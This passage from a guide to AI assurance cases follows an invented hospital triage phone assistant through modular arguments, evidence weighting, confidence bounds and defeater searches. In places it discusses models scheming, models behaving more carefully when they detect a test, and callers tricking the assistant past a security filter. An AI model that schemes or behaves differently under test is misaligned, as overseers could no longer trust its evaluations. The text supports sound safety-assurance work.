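The module owners may use the same words for different things. The security manager counts a false positive when the filter blocks a harmless caller, while the head nurse counts one when the assistant treats a routine call as an emergency. If both report a false positive rate of 2%, the director could reasonably assume that they measured the same thing. The owners may also use different words for the same thing. Kapusta and colleagues note that security specialists speak of threats and exploits where safety engineers speak of hazards and mishaps, and that even "AI" and "model" vary in meaning from field to field.

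The remedy is to define the terms of the top claim and make every module use those definitions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) does this for a computer simulation of UK airspace in which researchers train AI agents to control air traffic. The top claim is that the simulation has "sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses", and the paper defines six terms in that claim separately. Accuracy is how closely the simulation matches recorded data. Fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace, for instance whether it includes everything relevant and whether aircraft move in physically possible ways. A simulation could reproduce past flights closely and still leave out part of what a controller has to deal with.

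The best common measure for the hospital is what happens to the caller. The security manager should report how many emergency callers the filter blocks, as well as how many attacks it stops. The number of blocked emergency callers can then go directly into the calculation for the top claim.

Modules also share evidence. Keane and colleagues point out that one item may justify several claims, and sharing it avoids the repeated tests that slow down the Defense Department. The hospital can use one set of recorded calls to support claims about sorting, fairness and the filter. But if the recordings leave out callers too breathless to finish a sentence, all three claims are weaker than they look.

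Shared support does the most damage when the argument treats two claims as backups for each other. Barrett and colleagues found this problem in their trial with the fictional robotics firm. The firm had inherited an argument that an AI model was too poor at stealth to cause harm unnoticed, and too poor at understanding its own situation. Both claims rested on the same testing method, so a flaw in that method could undermine both. Barrett and colleagues rated the problem highly severe.

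An author can find claims that share evidence by listing, beside each item of evidence, every claim that depends on it. If two claims listed beside the same item are each meant to hold when the other fails, at least one needs evidence from another source.

### The language model as a component

The sorting module depends on a language model that neither the hospital nor the vendor built. In other safety-critical industries, the maker of a component supplies a safety argument for it, which the buyer can use as a module. Without such an argument, the hospital has to treat the model's behaviour as an assumption or find outside support for it.

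Developers have published safety cases, but they wrote them for their own decisions. Barrett and colleagues tried to use one as a component case. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The robotics firm wanted to rely on this argument for its coding agent.

DeepMind's argument did not transfer to the robotics firm. Its claim covered use inside Google, where the company could make assumptions about the quality of its own oversight, but a customer buys the model without that oversight. The harm threshold was also far too high. Earlier reviewers of the case took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas the robotics firm wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Both DeepMind and the reviewers had also identified reasons for doubt that nobody had resolved.

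Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of safety cases about whether AI models are aligned. They find that such cases are rarely used to work out, throughout a system's life, how to mitigate the harms it may eventually cause. Working out how to mitigate those harms is most of a deployer's job.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers supply three things with a model. The first is a statement of the conditions under which the safety claim holds, including what the customer has to do. Makers of railway and automotive components already provide such statements. The second is an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, so that customers do not have to work it out from the outside. The third is a set of published test results, tied to an identified version of the model, that customers can use to judge how capable an adversary their safeguards have to withstand.

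For the advice line, a useful condition might be "The developer tested this version on English conversations of up to 20 minutes, and the customer must reject any answer that is not the name of a queue." The vendor could build that check in an afternoon if it were told the check was needed.

Such component cases may get harder to write. Barrett and colleagues expect that arguments that a model cannot cause harm will probably stop working for the most capable systems. An argument that a model is aligned, and so would not cause harm in any setting, would serve customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of no case that makes this argument.

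When the developer supplies nothing, the deployer can build an argument that depends less on the model. The robotics firm narrowed its plan from general use of the AI to writing product code. It then defined the assured system as the things it controlled: its configuration and permissions, the monitors that check generated code, and changes that would help the robots cope if bad code got through. It treated the model, as supplied, as part of the environment, so its case made no claim about the model in general.

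This approach has drawbacks. Barrett and colleagues call designing and proving such controls "a non-trivial exercise". The firm's claim that its safeguards were jointly sufficient also assumed that they could not all fail together, and Barrett and colleagues left open whether that was true.

The hospital would face the same difficulty. It could add a simple program that searches the transcript for symptoms on the emergency list and overrides the assistant when it finds one. This guards against mistakes by the language model, but the program reads the same transcript. If the speech-to-text software transcribes "chest pain" as "just paint", both the model and the program will miss the symptom. An option to press 9 for a nurse at any time would not depend on the transcript, although some callers will be too ill or confused to use it. With both safeguards, the hospital needs to assume much less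 about the model. It still has to test the assistant on its own recordings and ask the vendor in writing for whatever the developer will disclose.

### When one safeguard defeats another

A joint argument will sometimes show that two disciplines have incompatible aims. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) allows for this in its approach, which is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). Balanced means considering safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and acknowledging that they may conflict. Integrated means connecting the social, ethical and technical work so that a reader can trace one to another, and grounded means following established safety practice. *The BIG Argument*, a guidance page from the same group at the University of York, recommends the approach for systems built on general-purpose models too. The approach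 widens what a safety case has to cover, but the person writing the case still needs a way to settle each conflict.

In the invented case, the conflict is over the security filter. Some callers will try to trick the assistant into moving them up the queue or revealing another patient's details. The security manager installs a filter that reads each transcript and blocks anything unlike an ordinary call. A blocked caller hears a message asking them to ring again. In tests, the filter stops 95 of 100 tricks, so it meets its guarantee.

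Unlike ordinary callers, distressed people gasp, shout, repeat themselves and break off. When the hospital runs recorded emergency calls through the filter, the filter blocks 9 in every 1,000. The assistant misses up to 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so the service as a whole may miss about 10 in 1,000, five times the limit in the top claim. With 1,500 emergency calls in six months, that is about 15 people where the claim permits 3, even though the security report and the sorting report would both show a pass.

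The security manager had assumed that blocking a call was harmless. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes the similar mistake of assuming that a robot's emergency stop is safe, when it can cause an accident if the robot is carrying a load or keeping its balance. Before treating any response as a safe default, the team should ask what would then happen to the person affected.

The team could make the filter less strict. If it blocked only 1 emergency call in 1,000, the service would just meet its limit, but suppose the filter then stops only 60 of the 100 tricks. A better idea is to keep the filter strict and have the telephone system put every caller the filter blocks in the emergency queue. Missed emergencies would fall to about 1 in 1,000.

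However, the filter also blocks 20 of every 1,000 non-emergency calls, and all of those would now join the emergency queue. If the assistant already sends 85 in 1,000 of the others there by mistake, the total comes to about 103 per 1,000, above the 100 that the top claim allows. The solution to the first problem has broken the other half of the claim, and the team would not have noticed if it had looked only at missed emergencies.

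So the team tries again, this time having a nurse answer each blocked call immediately and decide which queue it belongs in. There would be about 580 such calls in six months, or roughly three a day. Even if the nurse cautiously put half of the harmless callers in the emergency queue, the total would be about 93 in 1,000. The filter would still stop the same tricks from reaching the assistant.

This version depends on new assumptions, and each needs an owner. A nurse has to be free to answer, so the hospital may have to change its condition about two nurses on duty. Someone could also tie up the nurses by flooding the line with recorded gibberish. The security manager can guard against that, but must not block a number that calls repeatedly, because a frightened person will redial.

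The owners could settle this conflict themselves because a redesign met both goals. If the hospital had no nurse to spare, somebody would have to choose between more missed emergencies and more successful attacks. Neither the head nurse nor the security manager should make that choice, because each is responsible for only one side of it. The author should present the options to the medical director, with the number of people likely to be harmed under each.

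A legal duty leaves fewer options. If the law requires the hospital to delete recordings after 30 days, a better safety argument does not remove that duty, so the quality checks have to work within the limit. The panel could listen to a sample every month, and the hospital could keep the panel's verdicts, with names removed, after it deletes the recordings.

When the design has settled, the hospital should test the filter, the assistant and the telephone system together. The figures above come from separate tests and hold only if the assistant does as well on calls that pass the filter as on the vendor's recordings. The assistant may find it harder to understand callers who are so distressed that the filter almost blocks them.

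## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Much of the hospital's case depends on a result in the vendor's test report: the assistant missed 10 of 20,000 recorded emergency calls. The medical director, however, has to make a decision about future calls. Before anyone relies on the result, the author has to work out what it implies about those calls and how sure the hospital can be.

### From something measured to something useful

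The author uses the result to support a claim about recorded calls, then uses that claim to support one about live callers. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first claim "something measured" and the second "something useful".

Inferring a test result from an evaluation report is usually safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of a claim that a model scored no higher than an apprentice's baseline on a set of hacking tasks. A reader who trusts the evaluation report can treat that claim as certain. Most of the doubt is about the separate question of whether the model could help a real attacker.

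Bloomfield and Rushby show how the second move can fail with an example from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour, the US Army Air Force surveyed damaged planes that had returned. It found 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armour on the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had not survived. The measurements were correct, but they showed where a plane could be hit and still fly, so he recommended armour where there were no holes.

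The vendor's recordings may have the same gap. If the vendor kept only completed calls, the recordings leave out everyone who collapsed or hung up partway through.

In established fields, a tested theory supports the second move. For example, software engineers can explain why a certain kind of test coverage shows that a program contains no unreachable code. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) found no such theories behind AI evaluations. They wrote that random testing, deliberate attacks by testers and similar methods "deliver very low confidence", because nobody understands in detail how the model works.

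### How much a result should count

A good result supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

> P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

Here C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(E|C) is the probability of seeing E if C is true. Suppose an assistant that is good enough for the hospital would pass the vendor's test with probability 0.9, and one that is not good enough would pass with probability 0.3. The ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the recordings are so easy that an assistant that is not good enough would pass with probability 0.8, the ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1.

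Multiplying the earlier odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A reviewer who started at 50% should move to 75% after the harder test but only to 53% after the easier one, even if both test reports contain the same score.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such quantities confirmation measures. They take the logarithm of this one, as I. J. Good and Alan Turing did in wartime codebreaking, so that irrelevant evidence scores zero and unfavourable evidence scores below zero. Another measure, from the economist John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C), which compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it. This guards against crediting a test with a belief that people already held. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an expert who is neutral about a claim (0.5) becomes confident (0.9) on seeing the evidence. Keynes's measure is then 0.26, which they consider "rather lukewarm".

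They also see value in asking reviewers the same thing in different ways. By Bayes' theorem, evidence raises the probability of a claim by the same factor as the truth of the claim raises the probability of the evidence. Suppose the head nurse thinks that a test result makes the claim 1.8 times as probable, but also that a good assistant is only 1.1 times as likely as an average one to get that result. These answers conflict, so the author should ask what the nurse had in mind.

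The same reasoning shows which evidence to collect next. After a first result E1, a second result E2 multiplies the probability of the claim by P(E2|C and E1)/P(E2|E1). This factor is large when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if the claim is also true. If the assistant has passed tests on 10,000 recordings, it would very likely pass on 1,000 more from the same collection, so the hospital would learn little from testing them. It would learn more by having nurses play callers who insist that they are fine while describing a heart attack.

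None of this settles how much evidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold, presumably because the right one depends on what is at stake. The hospital should therefore set its own threshold before the tests begin, as it did with the acceptance criterion.

### AI evaluations as evidence

P(E|not C) is the more useful term in the ratio for AI evaluations. To estimate it, the author has to consider how an unsuitable system might still pass.

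A system might pass a test because the test measures a proxy. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The tool finds cracks about as often as experts do when both look at the same photographs. But the owner wants a tool as good as an expert who inspects the structure in person, and experts may find more cracks that way, so the tool could match them on every photograph and still be worse than the inspection it replaces.

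The government pilot that Lee and colleagues described in 2026 measured agreement between reviewers, which is also a proxy. A biased AI reviewer can score at least as well on agreement as a fair one, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less as evidence of fairness. The hospital's panel of senior nurses is a proxy too, because its members listen to recordings and cannot ask, as a nurse on the telephone could, whether the pain spreads to the arm.

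A system can also pass because the test conditions are easier than real use. DeepMind's safety case assumed oversight that the fictional robotics firm did not have. The hospital can narrow this gap with a silent trial, in which nurses answer every call as usual while the assistant listens and sorts in the background, so the callers and telephone lines are real. The trial still differs from real use because callers are speaking to a nurse, and they may tell a machine less.

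If a model behaves more carefully whenever it detects a test, a bad model will pass about as often as a good one, and the ratio approaches 1. Adding more test questions does not help if they all contain the same clue that the model is being tested. It is also hard to test whether a model has this ability, since a model that has it could hide it. This is a particular problem for the robotics firm, whose inherited argument relied on tests of that kind.

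A beep at the start of the hospital's recordings, or a false name in place of the patient's, might show the assistant that it is being tested. The testers should remove such clues, or put them into half the calls and see whether the assistant behaves differently. A difference would be a warning, but finding none would rule out only the clues the testers had thought of.

Sometimes the author can avoid relying on behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor will not explode like a bomb. One is a calculation that a meltdown is very unlikely to produce a dangerous arrangement of fuel. The other, which is much stronger, is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for such an explosion. For the advice line, engineers can show that the telephone system rejects any output from the model except the name of a queue. The model then cannot give a caller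 medical advice, whether or not it can tell when it is being tested. No similar argument shows that it will choose the right queue, so the hospital needs statistics for that.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the silent trial includes 1,500 emergency calls and the assistant misses none. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If the assistant missed 0.2% of such calls in the long run, the chance of no misses in 1,500 calls would be 0.998 to the power of 1,500, or about 5%. The result therefore puts an upper bound of about 0.2% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of calls gives approximately this bound.

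A single miss in the 1,500 calls raises the bound to about 3.2 in 1,000, above the 2 in 1,000 that the hospital's top claim allows. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through the trial without a miss, so a hospital that insists on this test will probably reject a good assistant. A larger trial would fix this. The vendor's 10 misses in 20,000 calls give a bound of about 0.85 in 1,000, but only for callers like those on the recordings.

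All these bounds assume that the calls are independent and resemble future calls, and that the panel judged them correctly. If 300 frequent callers made the 1,500 calls, the trial provides less information than 1,500 independent calls would. The bounds are also much weaker for small groups. If 150 of the calls came from people with slurred speech, finding no misses among those calls would show only that the miss rate for this group is below about 2%.

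"95% confidence" here means that an assistant with a miss rate of 0.2% or more would do this well at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the miss rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.2%. Working out that probability also requires some view of how good the assistant was likely to be before the test.

Testing alone cannot show very low failure rates, because the number of tests needed grows as the rate shrinks. To show that the assistant misses no more than 1 emergency in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 emergency calls without a miss, which would take ten years to collect. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that testing for the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies of the system running at once, it would still take more than a century.

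### Starting from what people already believe

Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, which have a very good safety record. Engineers can justify certification because they have reasons to trust the software before testing starts, such as how they designed and checked it. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that earlier confidence with the test results. It is conservative because it makes the least favourable assumption about whatever the engineers have not claimed to know.

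Suppose assessors are 95% sure that the software has no critical faults. If it then runs for a period without a critical failure, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that it will probably run for ten times as long again without one. Without that earlier confidence, the same test would give only about an even chance of it running that long again without a critical failure.

The improvement comes mostly from the engineers' starting belief. Before anyone ran a test, their 95% confidence that there were no critical faults already implied at least a 95% chance of completing those further hours. After the test, the chance is at least 96%, even on the least favourable assumption about the other 5%. If the engineers were wrong to be 95% sure, a modest test will do little to reveal it.

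Bloomfield and Rushby describe another way to reduce testing. At first, a manufacturer needs assurance for only a few aircraft over a few months. About 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate for that, and the operating record can then support assurance for each later period.

Nobody could claim to be 95% sure that a language model will never miss an emergency, but the method also works with a weaker starting belief. Suppose the hospital's experts consider the vendor's results and their own doubts about the recordings, and are 80% sure that the assistant will miss no more than 1 in 1,000 of this hospital's emergency calls. In a silent trial, the assistant then misses none of 1,500 emergency calls. An assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 22% chance of this result, and one that misses slightly more than 2 in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 4.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become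 18 to 1. The experts can now be about 95% sure that the miss rate is within the limit of 2 in 1,000.

If they had started at 50%, they would have reached only 82%. The author therefore has to defend the starting figure as carefully as the trial, and must not count any result twice. For example, if the experts had already seen half the trial when they settled on 80%, only the other half is new evidence.

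### Combining confidence across the argument

The miss rate is only one part of the case. Suppose the top claim rests on five subclaims, including that the panel judged calls correctly and that the telephone system catches every dropped call. All five must be true, and the experts are 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in all of them together is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 77%. If they are not independent, the experts can add up the doubts instead. Five doubts of 5% make at most 25%, so confidence is at least 75% in any case. (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence among the assumptions of this second rule, but the rule does not need it.)

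Confidence could be as high as 95% if the five doubts all had the same cause, since the subclaims would then either all hold or all fail. A shared cause lowers confidence when the supports are backups for each other. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if both depend on the same faulty transcript. A reader therefore has to know whether a claim needs all its supports or only one. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) points out that graphical arguments leave both this and how far the supports depend on each other to expert judgement.

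*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and four colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly confidence can fall when an argument depends on several uncertain elements. It examines a small part of a published argument about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Seven elements of this fragment need a probability. The team gave them invented values between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these values gave about 17% confidence in the fragment, and subtracting the combined doubts from 100% left no confidence at all. To reach 95% for the fragment, they needed about 99.3% for every element. A complete safety case has many more elements, some of which involve matters such as whether executives would really switch off a profitable product.

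Some of this pessimism comes from the rules themselves. Both lower the total confidence with each additional claim that is less than certain, so a thorough author ends up with a lower total than a careless one, and deleting a branch of the argument raises it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both rules, acknowledged these oddities and let users adjust the results by hand. In a note dated August 2025, they stopped recommending the rules for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2026) replaces them with a method that takes account of how the author divided each claim. The method combines confidence differently depending on how dependent or diverse the subclaims are and how they remove concerns about the claim they support.

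### Where the probabilities come from

Even a better rule for combining probabilities needs probabilities as inputs, and for claims about the future, experts usually have to supply them. In the Delphi method, experts on a panel give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

Barrett and Fox's team tried this with a language model in place of people. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated the probability of an event. The rounds continued until the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, with a maximum of five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers had changed least.

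They checked the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. On this sample, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The team then asked the panel about eight known objections to the cyberattack argument. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and gave the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past safety training, a 19% chance.

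The team value the method because others can repeat it, and ten repetitions did give similar answers. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Giving more weight to steady answers also favours copies that fail to change an answer when they should. And success on questions whose answers soon become known may not carry over to questions about one company's shutdown procedure. For now, the team expect human experts to do the job, perhaps with help from models.

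### The dispute over numbers

Many specialists think nobody should attach a probability to a whole argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' published examples and found that every method could give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system.

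Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they combined two judgements, whether the argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. They would calculate a probability only after people have checked that the argument is sound. This is a sensible precaution, but they had not yet tried their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples when they replied.

People who write and review assurance cases for a living are also wary of numerical methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them, recruited through the researchers' professional contacts. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. Most relied on review by colleagues, a search for defeaters, or checklists. Their objections to formal methods included the extra work and the difficulty of interpreting the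 results.

The extra work may be less than they fear. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that assessing confidence in a case with about 350 elements would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. However, their estimate assumes five minutes to judge each item of evidence. If each item took an hour, which is still quick for a clinical trial report, the 13 hours would become about 134.

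Another objection is that people are bad at probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss a well-known example in which a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people's answers average 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people are naturally good at judging how far evidence supports a claim, and that they answer this question instead of the one asked. If so, confirmation measures may suit reviewers well, but a reviewer who gives a probability may be answering a different question from the one on the form.

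Hafver and colleagues object that a number doesn't show how much knowledge supports it. An estimate of 90% may come from 10,000 trials or from a guess, and after a few calculations nobody can tell which. They would instead label each lowest-level claim true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is plentiful and points one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy. Otherwise, the case's author may assume the claim if somebody can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. If a side-claim is uncertain, the conclusion of the argument step that relies on it is also uncertain.

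This would stop the hospital from presenting a guess as a measurement, but it ignores how large each uncertainty is, so one small uncertainty can make the top claim uncertain just as a large one would. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument that still contains uncertainty. Few arguments about a language model would meet that standard. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real case.

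*Certus* (2025), Diemert and Weber's method, lies in between. Reviewers choose from nine levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain", and write a rule for combining them at each step. They can record separately that a test was excellent and that it has little to do with the claim. The words look less precise than percentages, which is an advantage if the judgements are rough.

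The dispute is easier to settle if the hospital separates two kinds of number. "No more than 2 in 1,000" is part of the top claim, and the trial supports it directly. "We are 77% sure of the whole case" is a judgement about the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly distinguishes a weather forecaster's claim that tomorrow will be sunny from the forecaster's record of being wrong one day in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an author who needs a probability put it inside the claim and argue for it there. They think confidence figures for a whole argument mean little in absolute terms, but can help to compare two versions of it or find the part that most needs work.

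That is a good rule for the hospital. The clinical safety officer can use the 77% to decide whether to spend next month on the panel or the telephone system. The hospital should not authorise the assistant just because the figure has risen above 75%.

### What to tell the person who decides

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends giving executives a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence and argument, the agreement among experts, and the numerical confidence, with a short written explanation. An executive can then see when the argument is sound but the evidence is weak, which a single score would not show. Barrett and Fox's team also suggest plotting a curve of the likelihood of different amounts of harm, although they could not produce one from their own analysis.

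Their advice on wording is easier to follow. The author should define terms such as "unacceptable risk", and describe a risk by how often harm happens. "One in ten patients has side effects" leads people to take the risk more seriously than "nine in ten have none". For the medical director, the explanation might read:

> The assistant missed none of the 1,500 emergency calls in our trial. If its true miss rate were 2 in 1,000 or more, a trial of this size would have no misses at most one time in 20. At 2 in 1,000, the assistant would put three emergency callers in the wrong queue every six months. Only 150 of the calls came from people with slurred speech, so their miss rate could be as high as 2 in 100. Our reviewers disagree about whether callers will tell a machine as much as they tell a nurse.

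The team also recommend testing such material on its intended readers, without its creators in the room. The hospital could show the paragraph to a manager who has not seen the case and ask what might go wrong and for whom. If the manager replies that the assistant is 95% safe, the author should rewrite the paragraph.

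## Searching for defeaters and settling them

The note to the medical director ends with a doubt about whether callers will tell a machine as much as they tell a nurse. That doubt is a defeater, and the author has to settle it before the director can rely on the case.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater can attack a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names for these three kinds, shown here with invented examples from the advice line.

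| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | "Nobody can ring back a caller who withholds their number" |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | "The vendor left out recordings that its speech-to-text software could not transcribe" |
| Undercutting | An argument step | "Callers tell a machine less than they tell a nurse" |

The kind of defeater matters because it shows what work could settle it. A longer silent trial would not settle the one about machines, since a nurse would still do the talking. The names of the kinds are less dependable, because Bloomfield and Rushby also used "undercutting" in 2020 for evidence that is too weak. It is safer to write down exactly which claim, step or item of evidence each defeater attacks.

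People also confuse defeaters with hazards. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that some published defeaters are ways for a system to fail, such as a power cut. They ask whether a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or replaces it. The search should add to that analysis. A power cut at the hospital belongs on the list of hazards. If it is missing, the defeater is that the list is incomplete.

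### What can happen to a defeater

Defeaters often begin as unease. Bloomfield and Rushby let anyone attach a note such as "I think there is something wrong here" to part of an argument. Somebody must later dismiss the note or refine it into a specific claim. The investigation of that claim then has its own small argument and evidence.

Investigating a defeater can end in four ways. If the defeater is false, the author refutes it and the case stands. If it is true, engineers can change the system so that the defeater no longer applies, or the author can narrow the claim so that it no longer matters. Otherwise the author may leave it in the case as a residual doubt and state the risk.

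Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping settled defeaters on file, because later reviewers tend to have the same doubts. A refuted defeater is easy to keep, but one that led to a redesign is harder to understand later because it describes a fault in a system that no longer exists. The author should add a note on what the fault was and what changed.

### When someone defeats a defeater

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, retells a philosophers' story about Tom Grabit. We see someone who looks exactly like Tom steal a library book, so we believe that Tom is a thief. Then we hear that his mother says he is away and has an identical twin, so our belief is no longer justified. When we learn that she has dementia and that there is no twin, our belief is justified again.

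The same reversals happen in an assurance case. Take the objection that the vendor left some recordings out of its test. Each new fact changes the status of the claim that the assistant missed only 10 of 20,000 emergency calls:

| What happens | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| The head nurse raises the objection | Unsupported |
| The vendor produces a log that lists 20,000 calls | Supported again |
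| An engineer notices that the log starts after transcription, so it would not list the missing calls | Unsupported |
| The hospitals that supplied the recordings confirm that they sent exactly 20,000 | Supported again |

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a claim can be true, false or unsupported. Attaching a defeater to a claim makes that claim and every claim that depends on it unsupported, up to the top claim. Refuting the defeater restores them all.

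Confirming the defeater usually leaves the claim unsupported too, because the defeater may not contradict it outright. For instance, the vendor might have left out recordings that the assistant would have sorted correctly. The exception is what Bloomfield and Rushby call an exact defeater, which states the opposite of the claim, so confirming it shows that the claim is false.

If a supporting claim is false, the argument for the claim above it fails, but that higher claim may still be true. For example, if the telephone system fails to catch some dropped calls, the whole service may still miss no more than 2 emergencies in 1,000, because few calls drop.

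"Unsupported" therefore covers two situations that need different work. If the investigation of the defeater is unfinished, somebody should finish it. If the investigation has confirmed the defeater, the author has to change the case or ask the engineers to change the system. A good register shows which situation applies.

### Doubts that stay in the case

Once an author labels a defeater a residual doubt, Bloomfield and Rushby ignore it when checking the argument, and the claims above it count as supported again. This makes the label tempting, but they require the author to show that the risk is small, considering both the chance that it was wrong to leave the doubt in and the worst that could then happen.

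They call a doubt significant if its risk is above the threshold for concern. The author can't leave a significant doubt in the case. A minor doubt falls below the threshold, but several could add up, so somebody has to count them ("10 might be OK, but not 100"). Negligible doubts are so small that even many of them together do not matter.

The doubt about whether callers hold back when talking to a machine is significant. If one emergency caller in 200 held back enough to end up in the wrong queue, that would be seven or eight patients in six months, based on 1,500 emergency calls, and the top claim allows three. The hospital would have to test this directly by having the assistant speak to callers and a nurse speak to each of them immediately afterwards.

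Sometimes nobody can state how much risk a doubt leaves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an argument about cyberattacks. If someone doubted that the developer's monitoring was fast enough, the developer would have to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Barrett and Fox's team suggest arguing instead that society could withstand such an attack, but that argument would need evidence too. Calling the doubt minor is only a guess until somebody can put a limit on the harm.

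### Building the whole case from refuted doubts

Some authors use defeaters for the entire argument. They try to refute the claim that a system is unsafe, rather than support the claim that it is safe. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed this method, called eliminative argumentation, from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Engineers have since used it on real systems, including the one that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

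For the advice line, the author would start from "The service misses too many emergencies" and list the ways that could be true. The filter might block too many callers, the assistant might sort too many wrongly, or the telephone system might lose too many. Each of these failures might also be tolerable alone while their total is too high. The author would then have to refute every item on the list.

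Arguing for a claim by refuting a list of possible failures needs the same side-claim as an ordinary case, that the list is complete. The two approaches are logically very close, because refuting "A or B or C" means showing that A, B and C are all false. They differ mainly in how people work. Someone whose task is to list failures is probably less likely to overlook one, but the finished case is harder to read because it contains many double negatives.

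It is also unclear whether refuting a doubt should increase confidence in a case or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves the question open. As with other evidence, a surprising result should count for more. Refuting ten objections that nobody believed adds very little, so the number of refuted defeaters is a poor measure of a case's strength.

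### Where to look

Authors who can't think of more doubts can use guidewords, prompts that a team applies to each part of the argument in turn. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a checklist that can be used this way, with prompts about faulty reasoning, future changes, missing interactions with other systems, and the biases of the people who wrote the case. Another prompt, "circularity", would apply if the panel of senior nurses read the assistant's transcripts instead of listening to the recordings. If the software misheard "chest pain", the panel would miss it too, and the test would record a correct answer.

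A counter-case takes more work, because someone has to argue as well as they can that the top claim is false. For the hospital, that person would have to explain how the service could miss more than 2 emergencies in 1,000, and would naturally look for the weakest point. Calculating a likelihood ratio also involves considering that a claim could be false, but for a single item of evidence. The author's colleagues or outside reviewers can write a counter-case.

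Red teams, groups whose job is to attack the argument, can work in rounds. Barrett and Fox would start with the people who wrote the case. They might run a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Colleagues who did not work on the case would go next, followed by outsiders. The writers would repair the case after each round so that later challengers do not waste time on obvious faults.

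The team compare this to a court, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. But that depends on both sides having time to prepare, so a challenger who gets one afternoon to find flaws in six months of work will not correct much.

### Asking a language model

Language models can produce defeaters in seconds. The best test so far is in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), where a model generated 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The cases were large, with 317 and 506 elements. Their developers confirmed about 43 of the defeaters (25%) as reasonable doubts or errors.

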